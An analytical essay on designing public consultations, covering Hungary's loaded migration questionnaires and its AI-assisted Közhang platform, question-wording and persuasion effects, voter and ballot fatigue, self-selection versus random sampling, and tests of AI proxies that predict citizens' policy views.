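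The briefing was a letter in which Orbán set out his position before asking people for their opinion. In the official English version, the Prime Minister's Office's *National Consultation on immigration and terrorism*, he wrote that the number of economic migrants had risen about twentyfold in a few months and that Hungary would not let them "jeopardise the jobs and livelihoods of Hungarians". He also wrote that Brussels had failed, so Hungary must follow its own path.

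The World (2015) pointed out that the first question in the Hungarian questionnaire asked about the Islamic State group and the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, and didn't mention immigration. Another asked whether people agreed with those who saw a connection between Brussels's "mishandling" of immigration and the spread of terrorism. People who thought Brussels had handled immigration well could deny the connection but had no way to dispute the mishandling. A third question, as translated in Hungarian Free Press' *Demonizing immigrants* (2015), a hostile commentary, began with "Did you know" and claimed that economic migrants were crossing the border illegally, without asking for an opinion on any policy. The UN's human rights office said it was "shocked" by the questionnaire and that some questions "actively promote hostility toward migrants", according to ANSA's *UN says Hungarian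 questionnaire risks spreading xenophobia* (2015).

XpatLoop's *Hungarian Respondents To Questionnaire On Migration For Stricter Measures* (2015) reports that by early June the opposition Socialists put the response at 5% of eligible voters, or about 400,000 people, and called the exercise a huge failure. People still had more than three weeks to reply, but the government's spokesman was already presenting the answers as support for a tougher policy. He said more than 90% of respondents preferred state support for families to accepting immigrants as a way of dealing with labour shortages and population decline, according to Daily News Hungary's *Government*. A country can do both. On 17 June, two weeks before the deadline, the government announced a fence along the border with Serbia, so the final results cannot have influenced that decision.

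In 2017 Hungary's government consulted voters on what it called the "Soros plan". The financier George Soros had proposed in 2015 that Europe take in a million refugees a year. Daily News Hungary's *'National consultation' survey expected to contain seven questions* quotes a state secretary saying the questions would cover the relocation of a million migrants and a plan to give each of them 9 million forints, about €30,000. By asking whether voters supported these ideas, the government implied that somebody was about to carry them out. It later claimed a record 1.7 million responses, about a fifth of the electorate, and extended the deadline by a week. Daily News Hungary's *Opposition parties question number of responses to government public survey* reports that several parties doubted the count.

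Low response may not have mattered much to the government. *Controlling the Narratives on Migration, Gender, and Europe*, a scholarly essay, treats the consultations and the billboard campaigns as a way for Orbán's government to reach the public without the press or social media. Pomarański (2017), in *Public Consultations As a Tool of Immigration Policy in Hungary*, also concludes that the ruling party, Fidesz, used the consultations for political purposes. On this reading, the 2015 questionnaire delivered Orbán's message to its eight million recipients whether or not they sent it back.

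### Közhang

The Tisza party's government replaced Orbán's in 2026. In August its commissioner Márk Radnai announced Közhang (roughly "public voice"), an online platform that he described as neither a petition nor another questionnaire, according to infoGyőr's *A közmédia megújításáról szóló egyeztetéssel indul el a Közhang* (2026). A private nonprofit company was to run it, at first without state money.

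Participants first read or watch an introduction to the subject, then give their views through an interactive story. The system looks for patterns in what they write, independent experts interpret them, and the resulting proposals go to the decision-makers. 444's opinion piece *A Tisza mindenkit meg akar hallgatni* (2026) says the plan was for AI to process and organise the opinions, and for participants to have no decision-making power. It was unclear whether AI would also talk to participants. The data scientist Levente Szabados guessed that groups of 10 to 20 people would meet in chat rooms with an AI moderator, but told Frank (2026), in *Nemzeti konzultáció helyett az AI alakíthatja majd a közös álláspontot*, that no outsider yet knew how the platform would work.

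The first subject was the reform of public media. Népszava's *Radnai Márk* (2026) quotes Radnai asking people what a child who switches on the television in a few years should see. The question assumes little except that there will still be a public broadcaster. It is also hard to turn into a decision, because almost any answer fits it.

More than 16,000 people took part over two months, according to Webrádió's *Radnai Márk*. That is about a hundredth of the response Orbán's government claimed in 2017. Graduates and people from Budapest were overrepresented, so the analysts gave their answers less weight. The organisers published the results on 23 November and were to pass them to the new management of the public media. The selection of that management had just finished, so participants could still influence the programmes but not who would run them.

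Even these mild questions gave results that depended on their form. When asked about the mission of public media, 34% of people named credible, factual information and 15% named independence from politics. When asked about its greatest values, 85% chose credibility and independence. People could evidently choose several values in the second question, since the shares add up to far more than 100%. A politician could accurately quote the 15% to play down independence or the 85% to stress it.

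Szabados worried most about the briefing. He told Frank that if it favored one side, the exercise could become another national consultation with subtler wording, though he didn't expect this to happen. Outsiders would find subtle bias harder to spot than the bias in the 2015 questions, which were obviously loaded.

### When an AI holds the conversation

A printed questionnaire is the same for everyone, so the UN needed only one copy of Hungary's to criticise it. An AI interviewer writes its questions during the interview. It can rephrase a question that someone has misunderstood, explain a term, or ask what they meant by an answer. This should reduce the errors that complicated wording causes, but it also means that no two people answer exactly the same question.

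Random differences in wording mostly cancel out in a large sample, but not if the AI words the question differently for different kinds of people. Suppose one wording gets 56% support and another 50%, whatever the respondent's age, and the AI uses the first with 80% of young people and 20% of old people. Measured support will be about 55% among the young and 51% among the old. An official reading the results would see a gap between generations that was caused entirely by the wording.

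The AI may also do the briefing, and AI can be very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people that compared hidden and open persuasion. One chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

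The small figure is more reassuring about AI assistants that people use for other things than about consultation, where the whole conversation is about the policy. A slanted AI briefer would combine features of both conditions, arguing about the policy at length, as the open persuader did, while people believed it was neutral. Neither study tested that combination, so its effect could be well below 21 points or possibly above it. Even if only one respondent in ten had a conversation that moved opinion by 21 points, and nobody else changed their mind, the overall result would move by about two points, enough to decide a close vote.

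A good briefing can change people's opinions. They may turn against a bridge, for example, when they learn that it will cost twice what they thought. But one-sided argument can produce the same shift, and nobody can tell from the totals alone which one caused it.

### Safeguards and what they miss

Before a national referendum in Britain, the independent Electoral Commission tests the proposed wording on members of the public and advises on changes. For the Scottish independence vote of 2014, it objected to a question that began "Do you agree that", because the phrase encouraged people to say yes. Before the EU referendum of 2016, it recommended asking people whether to remain or leave instead of asking only whether to remain. The Scottish and UK governments accepted the advice, though they didn't have to.

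An assessment usually takes around 12 weeks, so at 300 questions a year the Commission would have about 70 assessments under way at any time. It would have to save the full procedure for important questions and give the rest a quick check for known faults, such as loaded labels, hidden assumptions and double negatives. The procedure also tests a fixed text, so the Commission could approve an AI interviewer's opening question but not the rest of the conversation.

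A cheaper test, which works on far more questions, is to give random groups different wordings and compare their answers. Reliably detecting a difference of six percentage points takes about 1,100 people per version. Testing 300 questions a year in two versions each would take about 660,000 answers, which is a lot for a survey company but not for a government that already consults the public all the time.

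Differences in wording matter most when they change which side wins. In Barber and colleagues' experiment, support for medical marijuana varied by nine points, but it won easily in every version, so a government could act on the result. On voting by people under guardianship, 39% supported the right in one version and 58% in another. If respondents were split evenly among the versions, each version got about 380 answers, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than seven points. A government should report that neither side had a stable majority. Averaging the two results to get 48.5% would hide the disagreement between them.

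A binding vote generally needs one text for everyone, so officials would have to run the split test on a sample beforehand. They would also need a rule, fixed in advance, for what to do if the wording changes which option wins, such as delaying the vote until people have had a fuller briefing. Otherwise they could pick the version they liked. Split tests also miss any slant that all the versions share. If Orbán's government had tested two questions that both assumed Brussels had mishandled immigration, the results might have agreed perfectly.

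Balanced briefings are hard to write. In two survey experiments, *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (2021) finds that arguments against a measure work better than arguments for it, because people give more weight to negative claims. A briefing with three arguments on each side may therefore favour "no". Somebody also has to decide which sides to include. Letting the main supporters and opponents write their own arguments takes that decision away from the government, though minor questions may have no organised opponents.

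When an AI interviews citizens, the government can publish the prompt, the instructions it gives the model. This would reveal any instruction to promote a policy, but it wouldn't prove that the AI had been neutral. A model can favour one side without being told to, and an update can change its behaviour while the prompt stays the same. To check for bias, outsiders would also need to know which version of the model was in use and be able to run test conversations on it.

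The most direct check is to measure how talking to the AI changes people's answers. Officials could give a random tenth of participants a fixed text instead, then compare their answers with everyone else's. They could also split the other participants between two AI briefers, one instructed by supporters of the proposal and one by opponents. If support is about the same in both groups, people are probably responding to the facts the two briefings share. If it is 65% in one group and 40% in the other, the result depends on who instructed the briefer.

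## Deciding how often to ask, how much to ask and whom

A fair briefing helps only the people who have time to read it. If a government asked the public about 2,000 decisions a year, a citizen who spent three minutes on each would need 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Three minutes is barely enough to read a short summary and pick an answer. Swiss voters, who are used to frequent referendums, vote on about nine federal propositions and between five and six cantonal ones a year, according to *Overstrained Citizens?* (Stutzer, Baltensperger and Meier, 2019). Answering 2,000 questions a year would mean making more than 130 times as many decisions as they do.

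Officials can spread the 100 hours over the year in different ways, none of them comfortable.

| Schedule | Questions each time | Time needed each time |
|---|---|---|
| Four voting days a year | 500 | 25 hours |
| Once a month | about 167 | over 8 hours |
| Once a week | about 38 | nearly 2 hours |
| Every day | 5 or 6 | about 16 minutes |

If officials hold many small votes, they risk voter fatigue, where people become less willing to take part as the number of votes grows. A few long votes risk choice fatigue instead, where people put less effort into each question as the ballot gets longer. They leave blanks or use shortcuts such as voting against every change. Officials could also ask only some people each time, or have AI proxies answer for them, which bring problems of their own.

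### Voting more often

*Election Frequency and Voter Turnout* (Kostelka, Krejcova and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest study of voter fatigue. The researchers collected data on the significant elections and referendums held in 22 European democracies between 1939 and 2019, and built an index of how often each country had recently voted. Each separately held vote raises the index, and more recent votes raise it more. They then looked at turnout in parliamentary elections, which averaged 75%.

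The appendix to *Election Frequency and Voter Turnout* reports that each extra point on the index is associated with turnout 2.9 percentage points lower. An ordinary difference in how busy the previous years had been (one standard deviation) corresponds to a drop of just under two percentage points, and the difference between no recent votes and the busiest period in the data corresponds to about nine. Most of the effect comes from recent votes. Turnout was 2.6 to 3.5 points lower for each election in the previous five weeks, depending on what else the calculation took into account, while elections four or five years earlier made no clear difference.

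Countries that vote often may differ from others in many ways, so Kostelka and colleagues mainly compared each country with itself at different times. Leaving out any one country barely changed the result. They also found the effect in two natural experiments, where circumstances outside the researchers' control made some people vote more often than others. The 22 countries do not include Switzerland, the obvious test case for frequent referendums.

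Frequent voting seems to reduce turnout more at less important votes. One extra point from national elections alone reduced turnout by about 3.5 percentage points at parliamentary elections, 6.4 at European elections and 8.7 at regional elections, though the regional figure rests on only 43 elections. The estimate for referendums was 5.2 points, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Most questions in a frequent consultation would be minor, so they would probably lose more participants than a parliamentary election does.

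Fatigue from one kind of vote also affects turnout in others. Kostelka and colleagues found that local elections, European elections and referendums all reduce turnout in parliamentary elections, and that parties find it harder to mobilise people who have voted a lot recently. A government that constantly consults citizens about parking and libraries might therefore reduce turnout at the election that could remove it from office. However, this evidence covers formal votes, and an optional online questionnaire may tire people less.

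In *Understanding Voter Fatigue*, Kostelka (2025) tested whether people feel less guilty about staying at home when they have already voted several times, which could help explain the decline. He gave 12,221 people in Czechia, France, Poland, Romania and Slovakia a short story about Peter, a regular voter who felt busy at work and skipped a parliamentary election. In one version it was the only election that year. In others Peter had already voted once or three times. Each respondent read one randomly chosen version and rated his decision from 0 (totally unacceptable) to 10 (totally acceptable).

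With no earlier election, the average rating was about 4.5. One earlier election raised it by roughly 0.15 and three raised it by about 0.4. The type of the single earlier election (presidential, municipal or European) made no clear difference. A shift of 0.4 is small, and excusing Peter for staying at home is different from staying at home oneself. Kostelka thinks the experiment understates the real effect, because people judge others more harshly than themselves and because every version gave Peter a decent excuse.

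People who saw voting as a duty, or who were very interested in politics, were less forgiving of Peter. But the extra elections softened their judgment as much as anyone else's, so a government can't count on its most conscientious citizens to keep answering after others have given up. Kostelka treats fatigue as temporary, which fits the finding that elections stop having an effect after a while, but a weekly vote would give people little time to recover.

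### How the Swiss cope

Swiss voters cope with frequent voting by skipping a lot of it. The canton of Geneva has kept an anonymous record of who votes since 1996, so researchers can follow the same people over many years without relying on self-reports. Swissinfo's *Why voter turnout is so low in Switzerland* reports that, across more than 30 voting days, about 10% of those eligible never voted and about 10% voted every time. The other 80% or so participated selectively, deciding each time whether to vote. *Taking Turns at the Ballot Box* (Dermont, 2016) likewise found that most people in one Swiss commune took part selectively across 15 ballot decisions.

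If overall turnout is 45%, people who always vote account for 10 points and selective voters for the other 35. Selective voters therefore vote a little less than half the time, and turnout depends heavily on the subject. In June 2026, turnout was 58.9% for an initiative to limit immigration, compared with 46.7% in the 2023 parliamentary elections. A law on animal diseases, the only federal question on its voting day in 2012, drew 27.6%, according to Foellmi, Heim and Schmid's *Voter turnout and selective abstention in concurrent votes* (2025). If citizens were asked 2,000 questions a year, most would be closer in public interest to the law on animal diseases than to the immigration initiative.

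Swiss scholars disagree about whether this is harmless. Andreas Goldberg, a political scientist who worked on the Geneva data, told Swissinfo that low turnout is a problem only if some groups never take part. He thinks it is perfectly legitimate to leave a decision to the people who are interested in it. The legal scholar Léonie Marti replies that the same social groups stay away each time, for structural reasons, so direct democracy becomes a privilege of people who already have a voice. She objects to people being so overloaded that they stay away, but accepts that some skip a vote in protest or because the subject doesn't matter to them.

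The Geneva figures can't settle this. If young people voted on two occasions in ten and older people on eight, nobody would be permanently absent, which would satisfy Goldberg, but the average older person would count four times as much as the average young one in every result. Younger Swiss people do vote less, and those who never miss a vote are mostly middle-aged. The political scientist Wolf Linder compared Swiss direct democracy to a choir that sings in "upper or middle-class tones", especially when few people vote. More questions would overload people more, so Marti's complaint would probably be stronger under frequent consultation than it is now.

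A skewed electorate can still produce the same decisions as a full one. *How representative are referendums?* (Leininger and Heyne, 2017) used surveys taken after 148 Swiss national votes between 1981 and 1999, which asked non-voters how they would have voted. In about 11 cases (7.4%), the official result went against the majority of the whole public. Fuller turnout would therefore rarely have changed the outcome, partly because only nine votes finished within two points of 50%.

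Leininger and Heyne also compared the results with what parliament had decided. In about 27 cases voters overturned parliament's decision and most of the public agreed with them, while in about four they overturned a decision that most of the public supported. Even with a turnout of around 41%, the votes moved policy toward public opinion far more often than away from it.

This evidence is good but has some gaps. Nearly a quarter of respondents had no opinion, and Leininger and Heyne left them out. The non-voters who gave an opinion did so after the result was known and without having to act on it, and a campaign might have changed their minds. Leininger and Heyne also cite research by Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid on the canton of Vaud, which made voting compulsory in 1925. Turnout became almost universal, and support for left-wing positions rose by 20 percentage points, which would reverse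 many results.

Even a small error rate would also produce many errors across thousands of decisions. If 7.4% of 2,000 decisions a year went against the majority, that would be about 150 decisions. The rate could be higher if turnout fell far below the Swiss level.

### Putting more questions on one ballot

The usual remedy for voter fatigue is to hold several votes on the same day, since people already voting on one question can easily vote on another. Leininger, Rudolph and Zittlau (2016) estimate that turnout in the European election was about ten percentage points higher in German towns that held a mayoral election the same day. In Switzerland, Foellmi and colleagues found that holding a federal referendum on the same day as a cantonal election raised turnout in the election by nearly seven points. Turnout rises most for minor questions, because an important question brings in voters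 who would otherwise have stayed at home.

The drawback is a longer ballot. Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, measured choice fatigue with a natural experiment in San Diego County, California. Ballots there list candidate races before statewide propositions. Some neighbourhoods have more local races than others, so voters reach the same proposition after different numbers of choices. If these voters are otherwise equally likely to support it, any difference in their votes should come from the number of choices they had already made.

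People who had faced more decisions were more likely to leave a question blank or take a shortcut, such as voting for the status quo or for the first candidate on the list. Support for a proposition fell by about 0.12 percentage points for each place further down the ballot. Over 25 places, that is three points, enough to turn a 51.5% win into a 48.5% defeat. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without choice fatigue there would have been 8% fewer abstentions, and 6% of the propositions would have passed instead of failing.

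Results from Texas, however, suggest that a proposition's position on the ballot makes little difference. Since 1986 the state has drawn lots to decide the order of its propositions, so popular measures are no more likely to come first than unpopular ones. Across 240 propositions up to 2015, position had practically no correlation with share of the vote (−0.01). At most one proposition that failed would have passed if it had been at the top of the ballot. California doesn't use a lottery, but pollsters there often measured support for a proposition before the vote. Comparing those polls with the results of 242 propositions between 1958 and 2014 also shows no reliable effect of position, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as small as San Diego's.

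The two designs measure different things. In San Diego, extra candidate races push the whole block of propositions further down the ballot, while in Texas the lottery moves a single proposition within the block. Both results could be right if voters don't work through the list in order. Someone might look for the three measures she cares about, vote on those, and vote no on the rest, so the length of the list would affect her votes but its order wouldn't.

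In both states, each additional proposition on the ballot is associated with 0.3 to 0.4 points less support for all of them, or three to four points less for ten more propositions. Because ballot length isn't assigned at random, the reason is unclear. Long ballots may contain more weak proposals, or voters may resent being asked so much.

Politicians believe that the order of questions on a ballot matters. In 2012 allies of California's governor, Jerry Brown, changed the law so that his tax measure would come first among 11 propositions. The Texas results suggest that he gained little from it. A digital ballot can end disputes over which proposal comes first by giving each voter the questions in a different order, which spreads fatigue evenly over the proposals. This doesn't reduce the fatigue or stop tired voters from favouring the status quo.

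Swiss ballots are much shorter, and none had more than nine federal propositions on one day between 1988 and 2016. But Foellmi and colleagues still found signs of choice fatigue in surveys taken after the votes. Each place further down the ballot raised the share of voters leaving a question blank by 0.9 percentage points, compared with an average of about 4%. In official records the effect was only about 0.2 points and hard to distinguish from zero. How important people found a proposition and how easy they found it to decide mattered about three times as much as its position, so the Swiss seem to leave blanks mainly because they don't care about a question or can't make up their minds.

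Stutzer and colleagues looked for a wider range of harms, using more than 3,500 federal and cantonal propositions. Their best test relies on cantons scheduling their own votes largely independently of federal ones, so that some voters face more propositions than others on the same day. With five or more cantonal propositions, voters were about two percentage points less likely to be able to say what a federal proposition was about. But turnout rose by about two points, and voters were not consistently more likely to choose the status quo or follow the parties at either extreme. People who had faced more federal votes also tended to feel more influential and more satisfied with democracy.

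Difficult questions may produce "no" votes even on an ordinary ballot. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed people leaving polling stations in San Diego in 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have made utilities generate half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Supporters of renewable energy who voted against the measure far outnumbered opponents who voted for it. Burnett and colleagues suggest that people use a "defensive no" when a measure is complicated. But some of these supporters may have disliked this measure because it set no limit on how far bills could rise.

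If tired or confused people do vote no, whoever words the question gains another advantage. An official who wants to keep a policy can ask whether to abolish it and put the question on a crowded ballot, where some people will vote no because they are tired.

### When supporters answer more often than opponents

Self-selection can reverse a result without anyone cheating, because the people who choose to answer may differ from the public as a whole. Suppose 45% of a city's million adults support a new tram line and 55% oppose it. The supporters are keener, so 40% of them answer, compared with 30% of the opponents. The city receives 180,000 answers in favour and 165,000 against, and announces that 52% of participants support the tram.

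Higher participation wouldn't necessarily correct the result. Nearly 35% would already be an impressive rate. If it doubled, with 80% of supporters and 60% of opponents answering, the result would still show 52% support. For a given level of true support, the result depends only on the ratio between the two response rates. With true support at 45%, the tram wins once supporters are about 22% more likely than opponents to answer.

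Analysts often correct for this by giving less weight to groups that are overrepresented among respondents, as Hungary's Közhang did. This works when the people in each group who answer have similar views to those who don't. If tram supporters of every age, district and level of education are keener to answer than opponents with the same characteristics, the weighted result is still 52%.

Low participation also makes a result easier to capture. If supporters and opponents of the tram are equally likely to answer, it loses by 60,000 votes when 60% of the city's adults respond, but by only 3,000 when 3% do. A well-organised campaign could close the smaller gap in a few days. Participatory budgeting has the same weakness because it also depends on volunteers.

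Frequent consultation would probably make self-selection worse. Most people will stop answering long before the 2,000th question, while a property developer or a trade union can pay someone to watch for the few questions that affect it and alert its supporters. Ireland's consultation asked only five questions, and most of the responses still came from organisations.

### Asking a random sample

Drawing names at random from the electoral register would remove most of the work for voters. A random sample of 1,000 people measures support to within about three percentage points, 95 times out of 100, and the size of the country hardly matters. Putting each of 2,000 questions a year to a new sample of 1,000 takes two million answers. Switzerland has about 5.6 million voters, so the average voter would answer roughly one question every three years. At three minutes per question, that averages about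 one minute a year, compared with 100 hours for a voter who answers all 2,000.

This leaves plenty of time to consult people properly. Even if everyone sampled spent an hour reading and discussing before answering, the average would be only about 20 minutes per voter per year. Such occasional requests should also cause little voter fatigue.

Sampling would save voters much less time in small places, because a town needs almost as large a sample as a country does. If a town with 20,000 voters put 2,000 questions a year to 1,000 people each, every voter would answer about 100 of them. That would take about five hours a year at three minutes per answer, or 100 hours at an hour per answer. A town would have to ask fewer questions or accept less precise results from smaller samples.

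A margin of error of three points either way is also too wide for close decisions. If 52% of the public support a proposal, about one sample in ten will show a majority against it. If 51% do, about one in four will. Measuring support to within one point takes roughly 9,600 people, so officials could start with 1,000 and enlarge the sample only when the first result is close. If one question in ten needed another 9,000 answers, the yearly total would rise from 2 million to 3.8 million, which is still less than one answer per Swiss voter. Officials would have to decide in advance what counts as close, because otherwise they could ask for more answers only when they disliked the first result.

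Non-response is a harder problem. People drawn at random can refuse, and those who agree may differ from those who don't. If 40% of tram supporters and 30% of opponents reply, the city must send about 2,900 invitations to get 1,000 answers, and on average it will again find 52% in favour. The three-point margin of error doesn't account for this bias, because it covers only the chance variation in who is drawn.

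The problem can be large even among people who are used to being asked, such as the Swiss. Leininger and Heyne found that reported turnout in Swiss surveys was 16.5 percentage points higher than real turnout. Foellmi and colleagues, who used a longer run of the same surveys, put the gap at 21.8 points. Some respondents falsely claimed to have voted, and voters were also more willing to be interviewed. Leininger and Heyne also compared how respondents said they had voted with the official results. The reported yes share was off by 4.8 points on average, more than chance alone would be likely to produce, partly because some people say they backed the winner when they didn't.

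The San Diego exit poll had a similar problem. Student volunteers approached every second person leaving 13 polling stations, and about half agreed to answer. Of those who did, 71% said they had voted for Barack Obama, who won 63% of the city's vote. The choice of polling stations may explain part of the gap.

Both surveys had an official result to check against. A government that relied only on samples wouldn't have one, so it would be sensible to hold a full vote occasionally on a question it had already put to a sample. The difference between the two results would show roughly how far to trust its other samples, after allowing for people who didn't take part in the full vote.

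Raising the response rate often improves a poll more than enlarging the sample. If half of those invited reply and 60% of them are in favour, true support could be anywhere from 30% (if everyone who didn't reply is against) to 80% (if they are all in favour). If 90% reply and 60% of them are in favour, the range shrinks to between 54% and 64%. Officials can write again to people who don't reply, pay them for their time, and let them answer by phone or on paper. AI should make some of this cheaper, for example by interviewing people in their own language at any hour, though some people may refuse to talk to a machine. A legal duty to answer would be much less of a burden at one question every three years than at 2,000 a year, but it might produce careless answers.

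Even a perfect sample might not persuade the people it leaves out. A sample of 1,000 Swiss voters includes one voter in 5,600, and the rest have no say in that decision. Everyone has an equal chance of selection, but that may not satisfy someone whose street is about to become a tram route. Selective participation at least lets people take part when a question matters to them, whereas a random sample gives someone who lives on the street no more weight than someone who has never thought about it.

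Leininger and Heyne point out that referendums can make people accept decisions as legitimate, and that this depends partly on how many take part. Stutzer and colleagues found greater satisfaction among Swiss people who faced more federal votes, but this effect might not appear if the average person answered one question every three years. Samples therefore suit advisory consultations better than binding ones. If a government wanted to be bound by a sample, it could let citizens who object force a full vote, as the Swiss can with 50,000 signatures against a new law. The whole electorate would then have to vote only on the disputed results.

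### Going from dozens of votes to thousands

Nearly all of this evidence comes from places that put a few questions a year to the public, or at most a few dozen. Extending the trends in a straight line soon gives absurd results. In Kostelka and colleagues' data, each election held in the previous five weeks lowered turnout by at least 2.6 percentage points. Two thousand separate votes a year would mean about 190 every five weeks, which at that rate would cut turnout by nearly 500 points. The effect must level off before then, but we can't tell from the data whether turnout would settle at 30% or 1%.

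The trend for ballot length fails in the same way. If each added proposition lowered support by 0.3 points, adding 200 questions to a ballot would lower support for every proposal by 60 points, and almost nothing would pass. California voters faced 48 propositions in 1914, but spreading 2,000 questions over four voting days would put 500 on each ballot, about ten times as many.

Stutzer and colleagues expect more frequent referendums to improve the quality of decisions at first, as citizens, parties and journalists learn how to handle them, and then to reduce it once there are too many to keep up with. They found that the Swiss, if anything, knew slightly more about current propositions after a year with many votes, so Switzerland may not have reached that point. But they warn that even more votes could overstrain voters. A country without Switzerland's long practice might reach its limit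 sooner.

Moscow's Active Citizen came closest to that scale, and a typical vote drew about 1% of the people who eventually registered. Many of the votes were local or trivial, so the figure is a poor guide to turnout on serious national questions. But it suggests that making it easy to vote by phone isn't enough to keep people voting. Postal voting had earlier made voting more convenient, and in Foellmi and colleagues' Swiss surveys it was associated with turnout about six points higher. That gain is useful but tiny compared with a hundredfold increase in questions.

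A government could look for the limit by raising the number of questions gradually. Swiss experience supports starting with perhaps 15 a year for the whole electorate, spread over three or four voting days, and putting everything else to samples of citizens. Officials could then double the number. To measure fatigue, they could randomly give some people ten questions and others thirty, and shuffle the order for everyone. The warning signs would be more blanks, faster answers and more "no" votes among people with the longer list, and falling turnout at ordinary elections. To test for self-selection, they could put the same questions to a random sample with a high response rate. If the volunteers and the sample began to produce different winners, the government would know that it was asking more than most people were willing to answer.

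## Letting an AI answer for a citizen

An AI proxy could answer most of the questions that people are too busy to answer themselves. It would take its owner almost no time, but its answers would only be guesses at what she would say. Tests against real people's answers suggest that proxies predict individuals' views much less accurately than one would expect from the amount of data behind them.

### Building a proxy

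Before an AI agent can answer for a citizen, its developer has to collect information about that person. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where AI agents join discussions on their owners' behalf. Each agent interviews its owner and keeps notes in a text file, which it reuses in every discussion. Other developers rely on long questionnaires or past votes.

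The developer then gives this information to a language model. The simplest way is to put the owner's past answers in the prompt with each new question. Another way is fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's internal settings by training it on many people's answers.

Next, the model reads the new question and predicts the citizen's answer. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares telling a model to vote as a person's delegate, which follows her wishes, with telling it to vote as her trustee, which looks after her long-term interests. The two instructions can produce different votes even when the biography and the proposal are the same.

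The system also needs a confidence estimate to determine when to ask the citizen. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested this on people who answer online surveys for pay. For each question, the model chose an answer on a seven-point scale. If the model gave that answer a probability above 75%, the system submitted it. Otherwise, the system passed the question to the person. The system answered 51.1% of the questions, and its answers were off by about one point on average.

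The other 48.9% went back to the person. At that rate, a citizen facing 2,000 questions a year would still have to answer about 980 of them, which would take 49 hours at three minutes each. A lower threshold would save time but let through more wrong guesses. The threshold also depends on the model's confidence estimates being accurate. If the model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 80%, too few questions will go back to the person, and only a comparison with human answers can reveal the problem.

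Well-chosen questions could reduce the burden. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026), a paper on assistants that adjust things like window blinds, argues that what to ask should depend on why the system is uncertain. If a voting proxy has no information on whether its owner would pay higher taxes for better buses, it could ask her once and use the answer in dozens of votes. If it already has that answer but can't predict her view of a bus lane on her own street, it should ask about the lane. Some people will have no settled preference however often the proxy asks, and leaving their answer blank would be more honest.

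### The Brazilian experiment

In 2024, Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo published the best-known test of proxies on policy questions, a Brazilian study. It used 67 policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The 267 volunteers chose between pairs of these policies 8,719 times, or about 33 times each.

The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. The main test measured how well the models could then predict the other half's choices using only facts such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation, without any of those volunteers' own past answers.

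The best model, Llama 2, predicted 77% of the choices correctly, and the next three predicted about 70%. Random guessing would get 50%. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models did better than the rule that people back their own side's candidate, sometimes by a large margin. For left-wing volunteers and Lula's proposals, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The rule can't make a prediction when both proposals come from the same candidate, but the models were right in 65% to 77% of those cases.

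The models also helped estimate the group's overall priorities. The researchers scored each policy by the share of its pairings that it won. Scores from a random 5% of the volunteers, or about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in the whole group's scores. Adding predicted choices for other volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a sample of 25%, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. A government that can survey 1,000 people would probably gain much less than the 13-person sample did, because a larger sample leaves less room for improvement.

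All six models were more accurate for left-wing volunteers than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for non-graduates. Some also changed their answers when the two proposals swapped places, in some cases more than 30% of them. Without fine-tuning, the models always picked whichever proposal came first. The models are old (the most familiar is GPT-3.5), so their exact scores are weak evidence of what a proxy could do now.

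### Newer tests

Some later results look much better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that agents built from interviews scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, and 0.86 when they also had survey answers. Agents that knew only demographic facts scored 0.74.

These scores are higher than the share of answers the agents got right, because the researchers divided each agent's accuracy by its owner's consistency when she answered the same questions two weeks later. They made this adjustment because people don't always repeat their own answers. If an owner repeats 80% of her answers and the agent matches 68% of her original ones, the agent scores 0.85. For another set of twins, built from the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions, the adjusted score was 0.88 and the raw accuracy was about 0.72.

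In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave those same twins a harder test. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes on subjects such as politics, privacy and hiring, and compared each person's answers with her twin's. They also tried giving the model less information.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
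|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, so being one step off on a seven-point scale counts as 0.83, and even random answers score well. Adding the 500 answers to the 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers predict which people will give higher answers than others, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The 500 answers did improve the correlation, but it was still weak, and it was weaker for political questions than for others.

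The twins did not predict the group's average answer well either. Peng and colleagues calculate that averaging the twins' answers was about as accurate as asking ten people. The main results came from GPT-4.1, but switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not solve the problem.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on a survey in which American Democrats and Republicans guessed how hostile the other party was to their own. This should have been an easier test, because the models knew each person's party. Respondents' guesses differed from the other party's real attitudes by 24 to 38 points. GPT-5.4's estimates of these gaps were off by 23 points on average, about half the error of the older GPT-4.1-mini. But the correlation between its answers and individuals' real answers was only 0.22, compared with 0.19 for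 the older model.

Better models therefore seem to improve estimates for groups faster than predictions for individuals. Most of these studies didn't ask people to vote on policies, and a proxy built from years of conversation with its owner might do better than one built from a questionnaire. Still, none of the studies shows proxies getting 85% of new policy questions right.

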